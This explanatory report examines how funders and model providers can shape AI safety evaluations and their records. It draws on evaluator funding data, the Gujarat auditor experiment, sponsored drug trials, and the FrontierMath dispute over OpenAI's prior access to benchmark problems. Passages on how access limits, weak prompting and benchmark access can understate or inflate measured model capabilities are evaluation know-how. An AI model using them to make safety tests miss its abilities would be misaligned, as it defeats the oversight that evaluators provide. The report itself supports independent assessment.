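# Sponsor and provider influence over AI safety evaluations and assurance records

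## How support for an evaluation can become control of its record

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Developers run many evaluations of their own models, and outsiders run others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds only a small number of specialized private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

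The tests differ a good deal in cost. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main types. In an automated test, software sends the model questions, and another language model often grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. An agent test gives the model tools and a task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model or get around its safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

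The results go into an evaluation record, which consists of the documents that state what the evaluators tested, how they tested it, what they found, and the limits of the evaluation, including any later corrections. A system card is the developer's own account of a model's testing and safeguards, usually published with the model. An evaluator's report is written by the outside body that did the evaluation. An audit opinion is an auditor's judgment on whether a company has met stated criteria, such as the promises in its own safety framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit.

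Developers use the record to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Regulators and business customers, most of whom cannot run such tests themselves, also rely on it, as do investors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark scores among the factors that guide how funders allocate capital, along with market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. A developer that helps pay for an evaluation may therefore be paying for a document that affects its own access to funding.

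Readers can easily infer more from the record than it supports. The AI Security Institute wrote in that early account that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Wording therefore matters a great deal, because when a test finds nothing, somebody has to decide whether to report that the model is safe or that the test was weak.

### What supporters supply

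A sponsor is anyone who pays for an evaluation or for the body that performs it. A provider is anyone who supplies the models, computing power, software or data that the work depends on. Both add capacity, which here means the resources that let an evaluation happen. They can do this without having control, which means the power to decide or block what evaluators test, conclude, record or publish.

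Money for salaries is the easiest contribution to see, but much of the other support comes in kind. Cloud companies and AI developers give researchers credits to use computers or query models up to a set value without paying. Developers also provide access to the model itself, either through the interface that customers use or in deeper forms, such as a version without its safety training. Some lend staff, who explain how the model works or join the research team, and others supply test data. Support can also include tools, such as the models used to grade tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, treats automatically graded tests as a practical foundation for third-party work. The grader in these tests is often a commercial language model.

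An evaluator can refuse payment from an AI developer and still need other support from it. METR, a research organization that assesses risks from frontier models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Asking only about cash funding would miss this support.

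### Nine decisions to look for

Whether a supporter has control depends on who makes particular decisions. The table divides power over an evaluation into nine decision rights. The list is for organizing and comparing the cases in later sections, and it does not come from any law or standard.

| Decision right | What the holder decides | How the choice can shape the record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Who does the work | A sponsor can pass over evaluators with a name for severity |
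| Scope | Which systems, versions and risks the work covers | A risk outside the scope produces no finding |
| Pass criteria | Which result counts as acceptable | A threshold chosen after the test can fit the result |
| Access and time | Which model version and information, and for how long | A short window rules out slow methods |
| Methods | Which tests, prompts, graders and analyses | Weak prompting makes a model look less capable |
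| Conclusions | How to interpret results and word their limits | "No evidence of risk" and "a test too weak to detect risk" can rest on the same data |
| Publication and redaction | Whether, when and in what form others read the report | Readers may get the reassuring half |
| Custody and amendment | Who keeps the logs and reports, and who may correct them | An error can stand, or a finding can change without notice |
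| Renewal | Whether money or access continues | An evaluator may think of the next contract while writing up this one |

One party seldom holds all nine rights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three functions of outside assessment, and each divides the rights differently. In confirmation, the assessor checks how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In what the Forum calls robustness work, assessors select their own methods. In supplementation, outside specialists design tests for the developer's internal use, so they contribute skill while the developer may keep nearly all the rights. In all three, the Forum would have developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information necessary. In practice, the party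 that already has the information usually decides what is necessary.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They write that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. These writers have an interest too, since they work for organizations that promote or perform independent evaluation, while the Forum represents the companies. Because the two accounts come from opposing sides, their agreement about who sets the terms of access is telling.

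### Designing a test and being able to run it

Adan and colleagues offer the most developed account of how capacity and control can diverge. Their starting point is a 2025 exercise in which government institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and annotated it. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing, and according to the reports, the lead ran Kenya's tasks. Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but this doesn't show that Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone, and the public documents give no sign that its staff ran a model. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, meaning that an institution takes part without authority over priorities, methods, publication or continuity.

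The framework has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority covers who chooses the targets, harms, measures and scoring, and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority covers who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. Within design authority, the framework distinguishes setting an evaluation's rules from contributing tasks or languages under rules that others set, as Kenya did. Access concerns the terms on which resources are provided, such as duration and renewal. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. The framework defines an evaluator as independent when it can exercise its own judgment and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider, and can also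 run the tests, repeat them and keep going over time.

The team applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers coded the published documents separately and then resolved their differences. They rated independence as partial where African teams designed the work but depended on outside infrastructure, as with the benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench. IrokoBench ran on credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. Only two projects were rated high. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which bought about 20 hours of GPU time with a foundation grant, and the other was SAfriSenti, a South African project that used its institutions' own hardware and some rented cloud machines. A team could therefore earn a high rating without being rich, as long as nobody could take away its resources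 halfway through.

As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve cases are also too few to support a statistical claim. In those cases, however, design authority alone never raised a project above partial.

They also checked whether their finding merely reflected poverty. They coded the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises of the international network, which gave 29 records. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Among the others, Australia ran tests in two exercises, while Canada, a rich country, had no documented model runs in any and did translation, annotation and analysis much as Kenya did. Canada may have preferred that role, but the documents cannot establish whether it did. In the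 2025 agent exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the graders. The records do not show that the division of authority caused the errors, but they show how a weakness could enter a report without anyone trying to bias it.

### Pressure without an order

Support can become control in several ways, none of which requires the sponsor to give an instruction. The most obvious is through the evaluator's fear of non-renewal. An evaluator whose staff depend on the next contract knows that a harsh report may lose it that contract, because a developer free to choose among evaluators can hire a more lenient one. If several evaluators expect this, the lenient ones grow and the strict ones shrink, even though each developer may sincerely believe that it picked the most constructive evaluator.

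Access works the same way as funding but is harder to replace. A foundation can replace a company's funding, but only the developer can grant access to its unreleased model. Drawing on the scholar Meredith Whittaker's work, Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access. They list what evaluators would be able to do if this pressure were absent: choose targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models come out, and attack a system without endangering their access to it.

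Late access to a model can decide an evaluation's result by limiting which tests the evaluator has time to run. The AI Security Institute sorted its testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which add manual work to bring out a model's abilities, take one to two weeks for the testing alone. The most thorough tier, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. An evaluator that gets the model eight days before release has no time for the third tier or most of the second, even if the contract promises freedom of method. Its report may be accurate but still rest on automated tests, and the Institute said nobody should draw strong claims from those in isolation.

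Narrow access has a similar effect. The Institute asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, without the training that makes it refuse, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). An evaluator with only the public version measures the model and its safeguards together. If the model refuses, the evaluator learns little about what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusal. A developer's system can also keep a copy of every question an evaluator sends through it, so the Institute named guarantees against logging as one way to protect its tests.

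Shared staff and social ties are harder to judge. Adan and colleagues report that Uhura's team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI, and that several of its co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. This doesn't prove that the results were distorted, and co-authors with such affiliations bring knowledge that outsiders lack. The Institute asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers before and during its work. But a person who has spent months with a team, shares its jargon and may want a job there will probably accept its explanations more readily than a stranger would. Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer, increases both their access and their familiarity with the staff.

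The last route is self-censorship, which leaves the least evidence. An evaluator drops a line of inquiry because it would annoy the provider, or writes "further work could explore" where "we found" would have been fair. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, as most research on this subject must, and those documents cannot reveal a test that an evaluator chose not to run. How often evaluators censor themselves is therefore much less certain than their incentive to do so.

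Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a report, which might explain how to defeat a safeguard or disclose a trade secret. But a contract clause that lets a company remove dangerous instructions may also let it remove passages that are merely embarrassing, unless the contract spells out the difference.

### One grant, two contracts

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, an evaluator spends $2.0 million a year. A developer contributes $1.2 million of that so the evaluator can test whether the developer's models help with cyberattacks, and the other $800,000 comes from foundations with no stake in the result. The evaluator has $300,000 in reserve. At the end of the fifth month, its staff discover that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards.

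Under the up-front contract, the developer paid the full $1.2 million in January. It has two weeks to point out factual errors in the report, after which the evaluator may publish what it likes. Under the quarterly contract, the developer pays $300,000 at the start of each quarter and may stop at the end of any quarter, and outsiders cannot see the report until the developer approves it.

The share of the budget that would vanish if the developer left is the same in both:

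1.2 ÷ 2.0 = 60 percent

The two contracts differ in how soon the developer's money could stop. The evaluator spends about $167,000 a month and would take in about $67,000 without the developer, so a $100,000 monthly shortfall would exhaust its reserve in three months. Under the up-front contract, the shortfall cannot begin before month thirteen, so the director has ten months to find other money, seven of them paid and three on reserve. Under the quarterly contract, the shortfall can begin in month seven, which leaves four months, one paid and three on reserve. A director with four months of cash can recognize the risk of losing the developer's money without the developer mentioning it.

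Budget share measures the financial pressure on an evaluation, but the approval clause gives the developer a complete veto over the report regardless of its share. If the developer gave only $100,000, or 5 percent of the budget, losing the money would hurt a little and the fear of non-renewal would mostly go away, but the developer could still refuse to approve the report.

The share also tends to be too low. If the developer adds $400,000 in computing credits that the evaluator's budget leaves out, the share becomes $1.6 million of $2.4 million, or about 67 percent. The calculation also leaves out access to the model because it has no price, even though the project would end if the developer withdrew it.

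Adan and colleagues code infrastructure as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. They therefore code philanthropic grants as evaluator-held and provider credits as only partly so. The same rule would count the up-front $1.2 million, but not the quarterly payments, as the evaluator's own. However, the rule covers only the funded period. Under either contract, the developer decides in December about the next year, and a cautious director may start thinking about that decision in October. The developer also chose the evaluator, picked the subject and controls the model under both contracts.

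### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, provides the broadest count so far of actual funding ties. It matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the body that performed it, and matched those bodies to their funders. It covered 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers performed 68 percent of them internally, and other bodies performed the remaining 166 or so.

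Different developers use the same few outside evaluators, who sometimes receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from the same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

Concentrated funding leaves evaluators with fewer places to turn when a funder leaves, which was the director's concern in the example. A critical finding about a field's main funder, or a strategic disagreement with it, would also affect many evaluators at once. Concentration does not necessarily produce bias, since a foundation that supports five evaluators may leave all five alone, and a government may have no wish to flatter anyone. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which argues for a common fund paid for by the companies,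 calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

The 68 percent figure counts evaluations without weighting them, so a quick automated benchmark and a month of expert red teaming may each count as one. It also covers only what developers chose to cite, so it omits outside studies that no developer mentions in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a different mapping that the Munich Center for Machine Learning lists among its 2026 conference papers, found that developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and that outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and performance disparities more broadly and rigorously. The two results are compatible because developers dominate the testing they report at release, while outsiders do much of the work on questions that developers neglect.

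The funding network in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, as its abstract acknowledges. The cases it shows of developers funding their own evaluators are therefore better read as a minimum, and an evaluator with no visible tie to a developer may be independent or may have an undisclosed one.

### Basic safeguards

Five protections recur in this field, and they act on different decision rights.

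- Disclosure tells readers who supplied money, credits, access and data, and on what terms, though it takes no right away from the supporter. Epoch AI's *Support Us* commits that research organization to disclosing industry sponsorship and data-access agreements, and also mentions that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio.
- Recusal keeps a person with a financial or personal tie out of the work; evaluators' own proposed minimum conditions cover it, along with model access and pay that depends on the result, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.
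- Separation of payer from evaluator puts another body between the company's money and the people who test its model, for example through a pooled fund or under rules for the licensed verification organizations that Kalkar and colleagues discuss.
- Plans fixed before testing make it harder to move a threshold or drop a measure once results arrive: the AI Security Institute reviewed and approved its methods and a draft report before it began work on a model, though it left final prompts and settings open.
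- Publication rights let the evaluator release its findings without the sponsor's approval, subject to a short written list of what the developer may remove and why.

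## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and sponsored drug trials: what changes when the payer changes

The best experimental evidence for separating the payer from the evaluator comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of industrial plants.

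Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required auditors to be recertified every two years, and let the Board strike off anyone who filed false reports.

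Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples they reported.

### The experiment and its results

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts, and each part had a weakness that the others were meant to cover.

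| Part of the treatment | How it worked | Its weakness without the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it | The fee might not cover the cost of measuring |
| Central payment at a fixed fee | The auditor got 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said | The auditor could keep the money and skip the work, or take a side payment from the plant |
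| Back-checks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of readings | Plants could still seek out auditors known for leniency |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The fee became 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks | Nobody could measure accuracy without back-checks |

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The comparison is clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors under the old rules reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit. They placed 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The colleges found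 59 percent of readings over the limit and only 19 percent in that band.

Across all pollutants, audits under the old rules showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the re-measurements did. The treatment reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at treated plants still put 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

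Some audit firms worked under both the old and the reformed rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the reformed rules. The reform's effect therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

A survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate is less reliable than the one for false reports. The drop came mainly from water pollution and the dirtiest plants, the change in air pollution was indistinguishable from chance, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from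 J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. The separate water and air figures in the economists' paper support that claim much better for water than for air.

An honest audit posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants. When the Board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than 1.5 times over. More honest auditing seems to have changed behavior mainly where the regulator was already willing to punish.

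### Why the effect of central payment is unknown

Every treated plant got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. This matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, which would reproduce only one of the package's four parts.

Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, just as pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus itself had an effect, although the timing was not random and something else could have changed that month. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, since a firm working under both sets of rules could have spent the money on better audits everywhere. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees without monitoring would have made much difference, because a rational auditor would have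 kept the increase or passed some of it back to the client.

Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the Board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the court did not approve it until 2015. Random assignment and fixed fees began that January. The on-site rechecks had not started by 2019, and Board officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the feasible suggestions. 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held the rechecks back.

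Accounts of the payment rule differ. J-PAL describes plants paying a fixed cost for their audits, while a summary of the research grant on Grantome describes central payment. Both could be true if plants pay a fixed fee into a common account. But if plants pay the auditor directly, side payments become easier to arrange.

3ie helped fund the experiment and J-PAL's affiliates ran it, so both have an interest in describing it as a success. India's national audit office, the CAG, was more critical. It found that in every case it checked, auditors had taken their noise samples only in the daytime, and the Board had not raised lapses with them. It concluded that the authorities were not following the High Court's orders with proper care. Assigning auditors at random gives them less reason to please the plant, but they can still save themselves effort if nobody checks their work.

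Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's model but had not adopted it by 2019. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 do include random assignment, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the audits will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, which would bring them closer to what the economists tested.

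### Sponsored drug studies

Medical researchers can't assign sponsors at random, but they have many more studies to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The number of underlying studies is far larger. In an earlier edition, the 14 papers pooled for one of the main results covered 1,588 studies, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

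In the review, industry-sponsored studies reported results that favored the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies did (risk ratio; 95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Their overall conclusions were favorable 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

The reviewers also used the standard measures of bias to check whether the industry studies were worse executed. They found no difference in how researchers randomized patients, whether they hid the assignments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported all the outcomes they had measured. Industry studies more often did well on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader using these measures would have rated the sponsored studies at least as sound as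 the others.

A trial can pass such a checklist and still favor its sponsor because the checklist takes the research question as given. Suppose doctors want to know whether a new painkiller works better than the drug they already prescribe. The company might test it against a placebo instead, or against the established drug at a dose too low to work well. Both trials will favor the new drug even if their randomization and blinding are flawless. The company might also run four trials and publish only the two with favorable results. The usual check for selective reporting covers outcomes missing from a published study, so it can miss a study that nobody published. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a similar list from researchers including Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review. The list covers the framing of the question, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

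The Cochrane review concludes that sponsorship leads to more favorable results. A comparison of this kind can't establish that, because companies may fund products that already look promising. The review also found that in industry studies, the stated conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). This finding rests on only six papers, but it is harder to attribute to the quality of the drug because it concerns how researchers interpreted their data.

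### Bias that auditors do not notice

The Gujarat auditors who invented pollution readings must have known they were doing so. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that among financial auditors, intentional corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more common. American company managers hire and fire their auditors, auditors often go on to work for their clients, and audit firms sell those clients other services. All three give auditors reasons to see things the client's way, and most auditors do not notice this pressure growing.

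They call this process moral seduction and illustrate it with a hypothetical example. One year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the violation together.

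The article is theoretical but draws heavily on experimental psychology. People on opposite sides of a dispute interpret the same information in their own side's favor. Even a superficial tie to one party changes how someone interprets ambiguous facts. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which is a problem for auditors because they approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared. Studies have found similar biases in professionals and laypeople.

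In later experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that ties to an interested party influenced people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private judgments, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments.

The evidence from real audits is weaker. According to the 2006 article, the evidence that a client's power to hire and fire lowers audit quality is only indirect, and researchers disagree about whether large consulting fees bias auditors. Researchers can easily show in the laboratory that people can be biased without knowing it, but it is much harder to establish how much of any particular audit failure this explains.

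Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of this line of research, which includes the *MIT Sloan Management Review* article "The Impossibility of Auditor Independence." The Gujarat results are more hopeful than that title, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But a pollution reading leaves little room for sincere misjudgment, because the auditor sends a sample to a laboratory and gets a number back. Financial auditors and many AI evaluators have to judge ambiguous evidence, and in the 2010 experiments, rewards for objectivity did not remove the bias. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that the remedy reduces made-up data, but much weaker evidence that it reduces honest errors in the client's favor.

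### Why disclosure may not be enough

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and often the one the regulated industry will accept. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms and pressure from Congress, it settled for a rule that let auditors keep selling consulting but required companies to disclose what they paid for it. As Moore and colleagues point out, the rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It had little time to work before they broke, so the episode is weak evidence against disclosure by itself.

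Readers learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how far to discount the finding. A risk ratio of 1.27 is an average over many drug studies, so a doctor reading one sponsored trial can't tell from it whether that trial is biased at all. Disclosure could also increase the bias of the auditors who make it, a warning James R. Martin reports in his summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. One plausible reason is that people who have warned the reader feel less obliged to hold back. Disclosing the fee also won't lead auditors to correct a biased judgment they sincerely believe.

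Disclosure is still useful, since the Cochrane comparison would be impossible if nobody knew who sponsored each study. Bero said in Medical Xpress (2012) that authors should report sponsorship and that anyone who relies on the results should take it into account. Five years later, she still complained that no standard tool for judging drug studies counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

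An AI developer that chooses its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract has the same leverage over it that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. If the fee doesn't cover weeks of expert red teaming, the evaluator will probably do cheaper work instead, as the underpaid auditors apparently did.

Back-checks are much harder to apply to AI evaluations. In Gujarat, staff from an engineering college typically went to the same pipe or chimney ten days after the audit and measured the same pollutants with the same technology. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform had a gross cost of $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaner equipment. A second team can test an unreleased AI model only with its developer's consent, and the developer will know when that team is coming. After release, outsiders can buy access and test the model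 unannounced, but that is too late to inform the release decision, and they can test it only with its safeguards on.

AI evaluations also do not always have a correct result to check against. If two laboratories get very different results from the same water sample, one of them has probably made a mistake, but two competent AI evaluators can get different results because one was better at drawing out what the model could do. Under Gujarat's bonus formula, an evaluator that found a dangerous ability that the checkers had missed would count as inaccurate and lose money. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit fixed, repeatable tests far better than red teaming.

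Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to join the treatment than it could use. Few private evaluators specialize in frontier AI, and a group that tests for biological risks can't easily replace one that tests for hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators would. But longer assignments also give evaluators and clients more time to develop the familiarity that worries Moore and colleagues.

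The lesson from drug research concerns the design of the test, so applying it requires no special access. Suppose an uplift study tests how much a new model helps novices attempt a dangerous biological task. The study measures the model's whole contribution if the comparison group may use only internet search, but the model will look less worrying if that group may also use last year's model. Either comparison can be reasonable, but a developer that chooses between them influences the result before anyone runs a test, and running the test carefully will not reveal that influence.

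Where a full re-test is impossible, a second team could review the saved transcripts and scores from the original evaluation. This would catch invented results, grading errors and unsupported conclusions. It would not show whether the first team's prompts were too weak to bring out a dangerous ability. It would also work only if someone other than the developer kept a complete copy of the logs.

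## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: developers as funders and privileged users of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, or a standard procedure, for scoring and comparing AI models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and saw its questions in advance. The main complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes, is that developers can have their models tested several times before anyone publishes a score.

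FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena measure what models can do, not whether they are safe. They are relevant to safety records because safety evaluations also depend on secret questions, repeated runs and decisions about which scores to publish. The FrontierMath dispute also made public some contract terms of a kind outsiders seldom see.

### How OpenAI came to own a test of its own models

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer, which is usually a large integer or a complicated expression that would be hard to guess. Since the problems were unpublished, they could not have been in a model's training data, so a high score was supposed to reflect reasoning rather than memorization.

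Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and Epoch needed its permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of OpenAI's next big announcement, so the first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI.

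That announcement came on December 20, when OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath. No earlier model had scored above 2 percent. On the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a footnote to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems, had their solutions, or had run the o3 test itself.

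In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on the forum LessWrong that information had been withheld from contributors. They had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

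OpenAI's terms kept the public from knowing about its sponsorship, but Epoch AI was responsible for leaving most of its mathematicians uninformed. Epoch later acknowledged that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the organization had told only those who explicitly asked.

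### What the contract gave OpenAI

OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see their statements and solutions, though there was a plan to withhold some solutions. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including rival developers.

In terms of the nine decision rights, OpenAI had bought custody of the questions and a temporary veto over one disclosure, but not control over the methods or conclusions of Epoch's own tests. This gave OpenAI much less control than a right to approve reports would have, but it still gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, and readers didn't know about it.

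OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but a developer can still benefit from a benchmark without training on it. For example, a company could try twenty changes to an unfinished model, score each version on the benchmark and keep the changes that help. This would partly select the model for doing well on that benchmark, even though no benchmark question entered the training data. The company could also use the questions to adjust the prompts and tools used with the model.

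An OpenAI researcher denied that FrontierMath's problems had influenced o3's training or the choice of which version to announce. In a statement copied by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher wrote that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after it froze o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version. The denial is specific, which makes it more credible, but it comes from an interested party and outsiders cannot check it.

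### The missing holdout and the o3 score

The usual protection against this kind of advantage is a holdout set, a group of problems that the evaluator hides from the developer. If a model does much better on problems its developer could see than on equally hard holdout problems, prior access probably helped.

Epoch had not finished its holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score, and its early statements about the set conflicted. In January 2025, Besiroglu wrote as if the holdout already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said that Epoch was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on the hidden problems. Later that month, Epoch announced that it was finalizing a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would still own them, but would receive only the problem statements, not the solutions.

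The economist Paul Romer thought that even this holdout was a sham. He pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that if Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could do the same once it had the statements. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but he was right that the design allowed it. He was largely wrong, however, in predicting that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch published its own o3 results on April 18, 2025, and they were worse than OpenAI's, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025). Epoch ran that test itself, but OpenAI could see the solutions to most of the problems, so the test was not fully independent.

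Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three innocent explanations for the lower score. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) or let the model compute for longer. The problem sets also differed, with OpenAI using 180 problems from a November 2024 version and Epoch using 290 from a February 2025 version. Finally, OpenAI may have tested a stronger internal version of o3 than it later released.

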